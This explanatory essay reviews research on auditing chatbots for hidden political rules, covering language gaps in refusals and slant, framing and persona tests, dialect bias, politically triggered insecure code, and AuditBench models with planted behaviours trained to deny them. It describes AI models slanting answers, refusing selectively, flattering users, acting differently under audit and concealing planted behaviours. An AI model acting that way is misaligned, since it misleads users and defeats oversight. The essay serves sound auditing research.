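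Pan and Xu's comparison is similarly weak because it covers only nine models. An exact rank test gives a p-value of 2/126, or 0.016, for the perfect separation of four models from five. But the American models all came from OpenAI, Meta, or someone who had modified Meta's model. If each of the six original developers counts as one observation, the p-value is 2/15, or 0.13. The regression used each question as a unit of analysis, so its much smaller p-values apply only to these nine models, not to Chinese models in general.

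Refusal counts can also mislead when the form of a refusal changes with the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused openly less often and deflected more often, avoiding the task without declining it. An auditor who counted only open refusals could conclude that a model was less restricted in Chinese, even though it was no more helpful.

### Questions that change in translation

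A language gap may come from the translation, since two versions of a question can differ in political content as well as in language. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in Chinese and translated them into English themselves, and several pairs in their published list are not equivalent. The left column gives the literal meaning of the Chinese.

| Chinese question | English question |
|---|---|
| China's internet commentators | The 50 Cent Party |
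| China's three years of difficulty | The Great Chinese Famine |
| The June Fourth incident | The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre |
| The 1959 disturbances in Tibetan areas | The 1959 Tibetan uprising |
| The Republic of China | Taiwan |
| China's treatment of Tibetans who go to India for the Dalai Lama's teachings | China's treatment of Tibetans traveling to India |

The English wording is blunter in the first four pairs. "50 Cent Party", for instance, is a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. If blunt wording triggers refusals, these pairs make the English refusal rate too high and the language gap too small. The last two pairs probably have the opposite effect, because the Chinese versions contain a name that Beijing objects to or mention the Dalai Lama.

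Each question accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of a model's refusal rate. If faulty translation reversed the outcome on ten questions, the rate would move by about 7 points. That is small compared with BaiChuan's lead over the American models, but it could create or hide a typical difference between languages.

Exact translation isn't always the best choice either. "Three years of difficulty" is the official Chinese name for the famine, and many people who ask in Chinese will use it. Replacing it with a literal translation of "Great Chinese Famine" would make the pair match better but make the Chinese question less typical of what users type. An auditor can translate each question in several ways and use the differences within one language as the noise floor. The comparison of two Chinese scripts by Ahmed and colleagues largely avoids translation but can't be extended to English.

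Translating the answers causes its own errors. *Model Audit* used Google Translate to put both answers into the same language before the judges compared them. This stops judges from favouring an answer because of its language, but the software may turn a politically loaded phrase into a neutral one, or the reverse.

### Thirty-seven countries in two languages

CEIAS found a much larger language gap in questions that mostly weren't about China. The author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, in English and then in Mandarin. A score of 2 or 3 meant that material about China had substantially displaced material about the country in question. The table gives the share of answers with these scores on the ten most sensitive topics.

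| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

When asked in English how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then described China's commitment to peace "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Other answers repeated slogans such as "non-interference in internal affairs" and "win-win cooperation". All four models answered questions about food, geography and education without this kind of language, so they could describe other countries.

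The training text could explain much of this. Chinese state media use these phrases to describe foreign affairs, and a model answering in Mandarin is more likely to imitate them. But that text alone doesn't easily explain why a model would stop discussing Australia partway through an answer about it. That looks more like a stock reply that later training attached to a type of question. If developers wrote most of those later training examples in Chinese, the reply would also appear more often in Chinese, so the increase from 24 to 59 per cent fits both explanations.

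Qwen's results are more revealing. In English, it inserted China's official positions into 86 per cent of its answers about other countries' policies on Taiwan. If this is one of the ten topics, as its rate suggests, it accounts for about 9 of Qwen's 14 points, so Qwen's restriction seems to have been mostly about Taiwan. Of its answers to 40 questions about Taiwan itself, 39 showed the same official slant. Qwen stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China before describing Taiwanese food, although it could describe other cuisines without a political introduction. A restriction this specific and this consistent across subjects is good evidence of a rule.

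The language gap also differed between companies, at 54 points for GLM and about zero for Qwen, even though their models probably learned from much of the same Chinese web text. The author reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to various hosting companies, so something that either the developers or the hosts did differently must have contributed.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The author ran the two languages almost four weeks apart, so a change in a host's settings in between could explain part of the gap. Claude scored all the answers, and no blinded human panel checked whether it applied a stricter standard in one language. Using only one wording of each question was a bigger weakness than asking it only once. The same 40 machine-translated questions were used for all 37 countries, so a poor translation of one topic would have affected the answers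 about every country.

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost the opposite result. The press freedom organisation gave DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official statements as questions in Mandarin. Rewording the questions didn't help either, and DeepSeek gave two nearly identical answers about the imprisoned journalist Zhang Zhan without mentioning her name.

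The two tests probably conflict less than they seem to. Reporters Without Borders asked mainly about China's own forbidden subjects. The closest question in the CEIAS experiment was about policy on Taiwan. Its rate was already 71 per cent in English, which left little room for a language gap, and rose to 95 per cent in Mandarin. The largest gaps were on other countries' domestic politics, such as the treatment of political opposition, where the rate rose from 23 to 65 per cent. But Reporters Without Borders gives no rates by language, so its "almost identical" is only an impression.

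### Slant and refusal behave differently

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured slant and refusals in the same answers. They drew 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from over 13,000 news articles. They put each issue into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, in three framings and two languages. They translated the issues and requests by hand. Each of four models answered the resulting 36,000 prompts once at temperature 0.

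A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as favourable, neutral, unfavourable or a refusal, with two degrees each of favourable and unfavourable. Its accuracy against human labels was about the same in both languages, so the judge is unlikely to have created a language gap. In the table, net favour is the percentage of texts on issues about China that were favourable minus the percentage that were unfavourable.

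| Model | Net favour, English | Net favour, Chinese | Refusals, English | Refusals, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | 1.7% | 5.3% |

All four models, including the two American ones, became much more favourable in Chinese, which again points to a shared cause such as Chinese web text. Refusals, however, rose by an average of 3.4 points in the Chinese models and fell by 0.2 in the American ones, a difference in differences of 3.6 points. For issues about the United States, the difference in differences was only 0.65 points. The increase in refusals was therefore concentrated in the models and issues to which a Chinese rule would apply.

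Lim and Röttger found that language affected slant slightly more than a model's origin did, whereas Pan and Xu found that origin affected refusals much more than language did. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true if models learn slant largely from text and refusals largely from their developers.

But the evidence on refusals is weak. Each issue makes up 3.3 per cent of the questions about China, so a model could produce an increase of this size by starting to refuse questions on a single issue when asked in Chinese. With two models from each country, even a perfect separation between the two groups would give a p-value of 0.33.

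The results on issues about the United States complicate the explanation based on shared text. In Chinese, net favour on these issues fell by 8 points for DeepSeek and 10 for Qwen but rose by 7 for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Llama. If shared Chinese text were the only influence, all four should have moved in the same direction. Lim and Röttger describe all the models as more critical of the United States in Chinese, which fits some of the issues with the largest shifts but not these totals. Some of the issues are also hard to interpret. For example, one is the growing cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a text that favours this cooperation does not favour the United States.

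### Refusals in Russian

Western chatbots can also answer in one language and refuse in another. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about politicians in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search could find the information. Its refusals generally matched the censorship guidelines that, according to leaked data, the Russian authorities had given to the search company Yandex.

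A filter or a trained restriction is a much more likely explanation than missing text, because few people have more written about them in Russian than Putin. Google had used a similar restriction on another topic. VentureBeat's *Google Bard AI appears to be censoring Israel Palestine prompt responses* reported that Bard would not describe the situation in Israel and Palestine, although it could answer questions about other conflicts. When Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, Bard's successor, it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

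None of this shows that Google meant to help the Kremlin. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) found that ChatGPT and Bing Chat also declined to answer more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. A rule that protected Putin would not explain the extra refusals in Ukrainian, but general caution in languages the developers had tested less could explain the refusals in both languages. Bard's refusals about Putin were more specific, so some restriction on the subject is still the best explanation for them. Its purpose may have been to avoid false statements about a war.

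Refusals in a developer's home language deserve closer attention. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined how 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. They also sent identical stock replies to different questions, which suggests a filter. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures, but they refused more in Arabic than in any other language, as did Mistral, a French model. Beijing has no obvious reason to want more refusals in Arabic, and weaker training in that language is a simpler explanation. Some of the refusals the researchers counted were just statements that the model didn't know the person.

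A chatbot can also refuse less in its home language because it says what the government wants. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* describes a test of Yandex's assistant Alice on claims about the war in Ukraine. In Russian, Alice never refused, and it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers. In English, it refused 86 per cent of the same questions. An auditor who compared only refusal rates would have concluded that Alice was freer in Russian. The test had only seven questions, according to Euronews (2026), so 86 per cent means six of them. But Alice also replaced a true answer with a refusal, which is direct evidence of a filter.

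### A strong slant with a small language gap

A model that repeats the official line in every language will have almost no language gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. Even its English answers described China as a "whole-process people's democracy" with a "fundamentally fair and just" legal system. In *Model Audit*, judges found its Chinese-prompted answer about China more favourable in 59 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. GPT-4o's share was 84 per cent in the original audit, so an auditor who looked only at these figures might think V4 Pro less slanted.

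To measure the slant itself, the same team compared different models within one language. *Cross-Model Audit* treats each of nine models in each of two languages as a separate player, which makes 18 players, and estimates a strength $s$ for each one. The probability that judges find player $i$'s answer more favourable than player $j$'s is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Suppose an average answer has a strength of 1, and an AI model's answers have strengths of 0.5 in English and 2 in Chinese. Its Chinese answer beats its English one 2/2.5, or 80 per cent, of the time, although neither is far from average. If another AI model has strengths of 40 in English and 58 in Chinese, its Chinese answer beats its English one 58/98, or 59 per cent, of the time, but either would beat an average answer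 about 98 per cent of the time. V4 Pro resembles the second AI model. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times the average.

That figure is less exact than it looks. Each model was compared directly with only two others, and the researchers inferred the remaining comparisons. One of the two judges was DeepSeek V3.2, from the same company as V4 Pro. The researchers also left out refused questions, as they did in *Model Audit*. Still, only a very large error could make a result of 40 ordinary.

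Ordinary web text doesn't easily explain V4 Pro's English answers. The American models learned from much of the same English web but described China in these terms far less. Chinese text can influence English answers, but in the retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues, its effect was clearly weaker in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek probably did something that other developers didn't, either in choosing its text or in later training. The answers can't show which, or whether anyone at the company intended the result in English.

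### Which patterns favour which explanation

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models from many companies describe a country more favourably in its own language | Training text | The companies share much of their web text but are unlikely to share a secret policy |
| One company's model gives the same official line in every language, and its rivals don't | A rule | Text in other languages seldom contains that line |
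| A model refuses to discuss one well-documented person in one language but discusses comparable people | A rule | The model has enough text to answer |
| A model refuses more in one language on all kinds of subjects | Neither | Weak language skills or general caution would do this |
| A Chinese model gives the official line more often in Chinese than in English | Both | The cause could be Chinese news or safety examples written in Chinese |

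Auditors of Chinese models report the last pattern most often. More questions in the same two languages won't reveal its cause, but questions in a third language can help. If the slant comes from training text, it should be weak in a language such as Portuguese, whose writers have little contact with Chinese state media. A weak slant there proves little, because a rule that developers trained mainly in Chinese might also be weak in Portuguese, but a strong one would be hard to attribute to Portuguese text.

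Comparing versions of one model would be more decisive. Some developers publish a base model, which has learned from text but had little or no later training. An auditor could have the base model and the finished chatbot continue the opening of the same article about Australia, in English and in Mandarin. If the base model brings up the leadership of the Communist Party in Mandarin, the behavior came from the text it learned from. If only the finished chatbot does so, the developer added it in later training.

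## What framing and persona can show

An auditor can also keep the language fixed and change the framing, or how a request presents its subject. "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "Write a furious speech about the Tiananmen massacre" concern the same event. If a chatbot answers the question but declines the speech, it may be cautious about angry political writing on any subject. If it declines both but discusses massacres elsewhere, a rule about Tiananmen is more likely. The auditor can also change the persona, which is either the user's identity or a role given to the model. Any difference in the answers could then be due to the model adapting to whoever seems to be asking.

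### Explicit and neutral versions of a prompt

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish caution from censorship by removing provocative wording. They started with tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and with a public list of prompts on subjects sensitive in China. A language model rewrote the tweets as blunt requests and adapted the listed prompts to six countries, including France, Russia and the United States. This produced 3,600 explicit prompts, half from each source, including a request for evidence that President Erdogan has lied to Western Muslims.

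GPT-4o then extracted the topic of each prompt and put it into a fixed template that began "Can you answer questions about". The researchers counted a refusal of this neutral version as censorship, reasoning that it contained almost nothing harmful that could trigger a safety rule.

GPT-4o also sorted the replies into complete refusals ($C$), partial refusals ($P$), answers with no refusal ($N$) and failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the prompt. The refusal rate leaves out the failures:

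$$R = \frac{C}{C + P + N}$$

If $R_r$ is this rate for the explicit prompts and $R_c$ is the rate for the neutral ones, the share of the refusal rate that disappears with the neutral wording is

$$S = 1 - \frac{R_c}{R_r}$$

| Model | Explicit prompts refused ($R_r$) | Neutral prompts refused ($R_c$) | $S$ | Neutral prompts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% | 14% |
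| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% | 0% |

In every model, most refusals disappeared with the neutral wording, which suggests the models were reacting largely to how the explicit prompts were worded or what they asked for. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most refusals by the distilled R1 and Llama 3.1 8B were censorship, but their formula doesn't support this, because the neutral refusal rate was less than half the explicit one in both models.

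The 26.7 per cent figure for Llama 3.1 8B is also unreliable because 87 per cent of its replies to the neutral prompts were failures, leaving only about 460 to calculate it from. The model completely refused 3.5 per cent of all the neutral prompts, half of GPT-4o's 7 per cent.

The distilled R1 is a better candidate for a hidden rule. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 70B on the full R1's output, so it shares most of its training with Llama. It refused fewer explicit prompts than Llama 3.3 but about 12 times as many neutral ones. Something in R1's output could have taught it to avoid certain subjects however politely a user raises them. But Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. Yadav and colleagues also conclude that refusals don't differ across countries, whereas a Chinese political rule should mainly affect prompts about China.

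### Removing politics from the model's calculations

The same researchers also changed the models while keeping the prompts the same. A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, and a simple classifier can often detect a concept such as "political" in them. A method called LEACE makes the smallest change to these numbers that leaves such a classifier no better than guessing. To find what to remove, the researchers compared 150 political prompts with 150 nonpolitical prompts about taboo subjects, which were also provocative.

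Removing the political content reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the explicit prompts from 63 to 15 per cent, and OLMo's from 21 to 9 per cent. If harmful wording alone had caused the refusals, the rates should have changed little.

But the edit may have weakened the models' ability to refuse anything. It stopped LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, from producing any usable output. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing an unrelated concept, such as sport, which would have shown how much of the fall came from this damage. The result also concerns politics as a whole, so it can't show whether the models have a rule that protects one government or a habit of avoiding all political argument.

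### A neutral question can be a different task

The neutral template changes the request as well as the tone. In the explicit prompt, the user might ask for a protest plan or evidence against a president, while in the neutral one the user asks only whether the model can answer questions. A model can comply by saying "yes" without disclosing anything, even if it would refuse the next question or answer it with propaganda. The topic summary can also keep the original accusation. If GPT-4o summarised the Erdogan prompt as "Erdogan's lies to Western Muslims", the neutral version would still imply that he lied.

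An auditor can separate tone from task by writing four versions of each request: a calm question, a hostile question, a calm speech and a hostile speech. Tone is probably the cause if the model refuses only the hostile versions, and the task probably is if it refuses only the speeches. The auditor should then repeat all four versions on a control topic, because a model that refuses hostile speeches about every government is treating those governments equally.

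Some features of a request are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues varied how much a request could help people organise collective action, because theories of censorship predict that authoritarian governments will tolerate some complaints but suppress attempts to organise. A model that discusses grievances but refuses to write a call to assemble may be following a rule against helping people organise. It may instead have learned general caution about unrest, in which case it should also refuse to write calls to assemble in Paris.

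Another design keeps the task fixed and varies the topic. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are campaigns to manipulate public opinion, and compares how often they comply when the claims are benign and when they are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of the benign claims but 18 per cent of the China-critical ones. General caution about information operations can't explain that drop, because the model accepted nearly all the benign claims. The China-critical claims don't seem to have been much more objectionable either, since ten of the 19 models complied with them almost as often as with the benign claims, or more often. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 per cent of the benign claims and 83 per cent of the China-critical ones, which looks like broad political caution with no special protection for China.

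Kimi K3's compliance fell by 64 points, but its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. The filter accounts for at most 27.5 points of the drop, if the model would have accepted all 55 prompts. The remaining 36 or more points must have come from the model or from something else in the service.

### Slanted answers that count as compliance

Yadav and colleagues deliberately excluded what they call soft censorship, such as selective framing and rewriting history, so their definition doesn't cover any model that answers every question with the official line.

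Jarvis AI's Czech article *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a benchmark that the German AI company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September 2026. The company asked AI models 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Xinjiang and internet censorship, and sorted the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for Mistral Small.

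DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so a count of refusals would easily identify it. But Qwen 3.6's answer to a question about censorship in the United States would count as full compliance, even though it followed a fairly balanced description of American practice with a defense of China's approach to governing the internet.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The refusal rate it reports for V4 Pro is also much higher than the 22.5 per cent in *Model Audit*, but most of that audit's questions were about countries other than China.

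In the same benchmark, 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, also followed the party line. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training examples, which Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Nobody has shown that those examples, only 0.04 per cent of the total, caused the slant. But the explanation is plausible, because Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to teach a small model to censor Taiwan. If it is right, Nvidia's model repeats another country's official line even though Nvidia did not choose to protect anyone.

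In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) found a similar split between refusal and slant. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. However, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, used official Chinese terms in routine tasks that only touched on politics, with wording that implied that Taiwan is part of China.

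Measurements of slant also depend on the judge. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. When Claude Opus judged the answers, the seven Chinese models used state-aligned framing in 18.4 per cent of their replies on censored subjects and 3.5 per cent on politically related controls, compared with 5.9 and 0.4 per cent for the two other models. The gap between the two groups was therefore 9.4 points wider on the censored subjects, which a rule would cover, than on the controls.

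On censored subjects, the Chinese models' average rate of state-aligned framing was 3.24 times that of the non-Chinese models with Opus as judge, but only 1.61 times with GPT-5.5 and 1.60 times with human labels. Opus missed this framing more often in the non-Chinese models' replies, which inflated the difference. With only two models in the comparison group, even Opus's result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

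The models also used more state-aligned framing, and refused more often, when the researchers asked for a narrative instead of a description of the image. An auditor who requested only plain descriptions would have underestimated both the slant and the refusal rate.

Some methods discard this kind of evidence. Osman and colleagues dropped cases in which a model supported a politician's post in one format and opposed it in another. That is sensible for finding a model's settled opinions, but it would also remove the contradictions produced by a rule that applied only when the model drafted public replies.

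### Prejudice that appears only in dialect

A persona can be implicit. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (Nature, 2024) changed only the dialect of a text and never mentioned the writer's race. They adapted the matched-guise technique from 1960s psychology, in which listeners heard recordings of one bilingual speaker in two languages and judged each voice, believing they were hearing two people.

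The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, including about 2,000 pairs with the same meaning. They placed each text in a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. The adjectives came from studies of American racial stereotypes that began in 1933. For comparison, they also asked the models about Black people directly.

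When asked directly about African Americans, the newest models mostly gave favourable adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "passionate", but text in African American English drew adjectives such as "lazy" and "dirty". These hidden stereotypes were more negative than any researchers had recorded in American participants. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial in which the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of these speakers and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second.

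To check whether the models were biased against any non-standard English, the researchers also tested Appalachian English, Indian English, and standard text with errors added. A general bias of this kind didn't adequately explain the results. Training on human preferences had reduced the open prejudice without removing the hidden kind, probably because the people rating the answers saw many questions about race and few about dialect.

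This is strong evidence that a model can pass every direct question and still treat people unequally. The prejudice is probably an inherited bias, though, because the stereotypes are common in ordinary text.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found the same problem in later models. They paired sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and carried this over into decisions. Naming the person as a dialect speaker produced more bias than writing in the dialect did, the reverse of the American result. Developers have worked hard to suppress open prejudice about race, but perhaps much less hard to suppress prejudice against German dialect speakers, which may explain the difference. An auditor who suspects bias against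 a group should therefore test both explicit labels and indirect cues such as dialect.

### Code for a customer in Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike used indirect cues to study a political question in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and added details about the customer that were irrelevant to the code. It ran the open weights itself, without DeepSeek's online filters. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the added context and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.

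When the prompt contained no political details, 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote had security vulnerabilities. This rose by 8.2 percentage points, to 27.2 per cent, when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports an increase of up to 50 per cent for politically sensitive prompts, measured relative to the original rate.

The Tibet result is less certain than the total number of prompts suggests. Each version of the context has 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 programs. If the baseline also had 250 answers and all the answers were independent, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.03. But with 120 other versions to compare with the baseline, about six would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Reliably detecting an 8.2-point difference would take about 410 independent answers per version. A consistent rise across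 many sensitive contexts would be better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

Refusals gave a clearer result. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, about 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after producing a full plan for the program in its reasoning. The Western models in the test always wrote the code, so the request was not obviously harmful. The refusals look much more like a trained restriction on a subject, although they don't show that the restriction was meant to cover programming.

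CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups, but says it lacks the evidence to determine the cause. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen narrow training affect behavior on unrelated tasks in other models, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

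According to the Washington Post's September 2025 account of the research, 42.1 per cent of the programs had flaws when the customer for an industrial control system was the Islamic State, compared with 22.8 per cent for the same requests with no customer named. China's censorship rules are unlikely to explain why the model wrote worse code for the Islamic State, so some of the effect may be a general reaction to customers the model associates with trouble, which could include Tibetan ones.

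An auditor could separate these explanations by requesting the same software for Tibet, for a remote region with no political dispute, and for a disputed region that Chinese censors ignore. If the code is worse for any remote place, sparse or poor training text may be responsible. If it is worse only for disputed places, general caution is more likely. A drop limited to subjects that Beijing restricts would suggest that Chinese political training was involved, but wouldn't show that anyone wanted insecure code.

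The auditor should also record which deployment of R1 produced the answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, but the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not.

### Adaptation to the user

A persona can also change an answer because models adapt to the people who use them. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. Abboud and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel, which found that models tend to align their answers with the user's political background. If a chatbot describes a government more favorably to a user who supports it, sycophancy alone may explain the difference.

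Ozerov found a related effect with information about the operator. Ozerov used a system prompt to tell models that they were working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than in the United States. Telling models that they were working in the United States generally made them less pro-China.

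Ozerov hypothesized that models also infer from a question's language what perspective the user expects, which offers another explanation for the language gap. An auditor could test this by asking each question in Chinese and English and stating the user's location in both versions. If language matters only as a clue to the user's location, most of the gap should disappear. If the gap remains, it would more likely come from the model's associations with Chinese text or from a rule that works better in Chinese.

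Assigning the model a role raises a different problem, because playing the role is part of the task. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues) tested six commercial models on 418 statements from German voting-advice websites. When the researchers told general-purpose models to answer as Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right AfD, the answers moved strongly towards her party's positions. This shows that the models can follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of which party they favour without one.

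A 2024 version of the study compared "You are" followed by a politician's name with "I am" followed by the same name, to distinguish role-play from sycophancy. The researchers expected different results but found no notable difference, and suggested that the models were adapting to the context in general rather than flattering the user. An auditor who writes "I am a journalist in Taipei" may therefore get an answer close to the one the model would give if told to play a journalist in Taipei.

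Models can also adapt to the auditor. When Ozerov forced yes-or-no answers, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models' reasoning more often discussed which answer was expected. Chinese models also gave official positions less often when Ozerov ran them inside software for coding agents. An artificial questionnaire may therefore produce answers that ordinary users would seldom see.

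### Comparing shifts on sensitive and control topics

To distinguish adaptation from a rule, the auditor can calculate another difference in differences, $I$. This is the shift between two personas on the suspect topic minus the shift between the same personas on a control topic.

Suppose a judge scores how favourable each answer is to a government, from −100 to +100. The user supports the government in half the prompts and opposes it in the other half. The results for three invented chatbots might look like this.

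| Chatbot | Suspect government: supporter | Suspect government: critic | Control government: supporter | Control government: critic | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to every user | +30 | −30 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| Protects one government from every user | +50 | +50 | +30 | −30 | −60 |
| Protects one government from critics only | +30 | +50 | +30 | −30 | −80 |

An auditor who tested only the government they suspect is protected would see the largest shift in the chatbot that has no rule. The second chatbot wouldn't shift and might look steady. The auditor can detect its rule by also testing the other government, because the chatbot agrees with its users about that government but not about the protected one.

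A chatbot can have a hidden rule even when $I$ is zero, because it could ignore personas and still praise one government to everybody. The auditor also has to compare the average scores for the two topics, as in an ordinary matched pair.

The personas must be equally relevant to both topics. A user who claims to be a Uyghur activist has a much greater stake in questions about China than in questions about Norway, so even a model with no hidden rule that adapts to its users would shift more on China. "I support the government" and "I oppose the government" avoid this problem because they fit any country. Nationality also works when the question involves two countries. Abboud and colleagues designed a test of whether a model shifts its legal analysis towards the user's country. If it does so for both Russians and Ukrainians, the model is adapting to the user, whereas a rule favouring Ukraine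 should shift the analysis towards Ukraine whichever nationality the user claims.

Romanou and colleagues found that adding any text to a prompt can alter the answer, so the auditor also needs a persona that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I live in a flat with two cats".

Comparing two shifts takes four times as many prompts as comparing two averages. There are four groups of answers instead of two, and their random errors add together, so each group must be twice as large to detect a difference of the same size. The earlier example, with refusal rates of 34 and 14 per cent, needed 136 independent prompts. Detecting a 20-point difference between two persona shifts, at similar refusal rates, would take about 540.

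## Whether the method finds rules known to be present

When an auditor claims that a commercial chatbot follows a hidden rule, hardly anyone outside the company can check, so a method that is usually wrong could stay in use for years. Researchers therefore also test audit methods on models that they have trained to follow known rules. A hidden behaviour added for this purpose is called a planted behaviour.

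A method's hit rate is the share of models it flags among those with a hidden rule, and its false alarm rate is the share it flags among those without one. A method that flags every model has a hit rate of 100 per cent, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate.

People who read an audit want to know the chance that a flagged model really has a rule, which also depends on how common such rules are. If $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $b$ the share of all models that have a rule, then

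$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose one chatbot in ten has a hidden rule on some subject, and the method catches 60 per cent of those. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, 57 per cent of the flagged chatbots would have a rule, but with a rate of 25 per cent, only 21 per cent would.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Most tests of this kind used only a few models until February 2026, when Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only on certain subjects. The two closest to a political rule are subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and casting doubt on AI regulation when specific laws come up.

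The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving this way. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave four versions of each behaviour.

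The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told to find a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could always chat with the target model as a user would, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The agent examined each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

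| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of generated prompts (three tools) | 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three prompt formats, without the generator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and replies from a version of the model nudged towards honesty | 22.3% |

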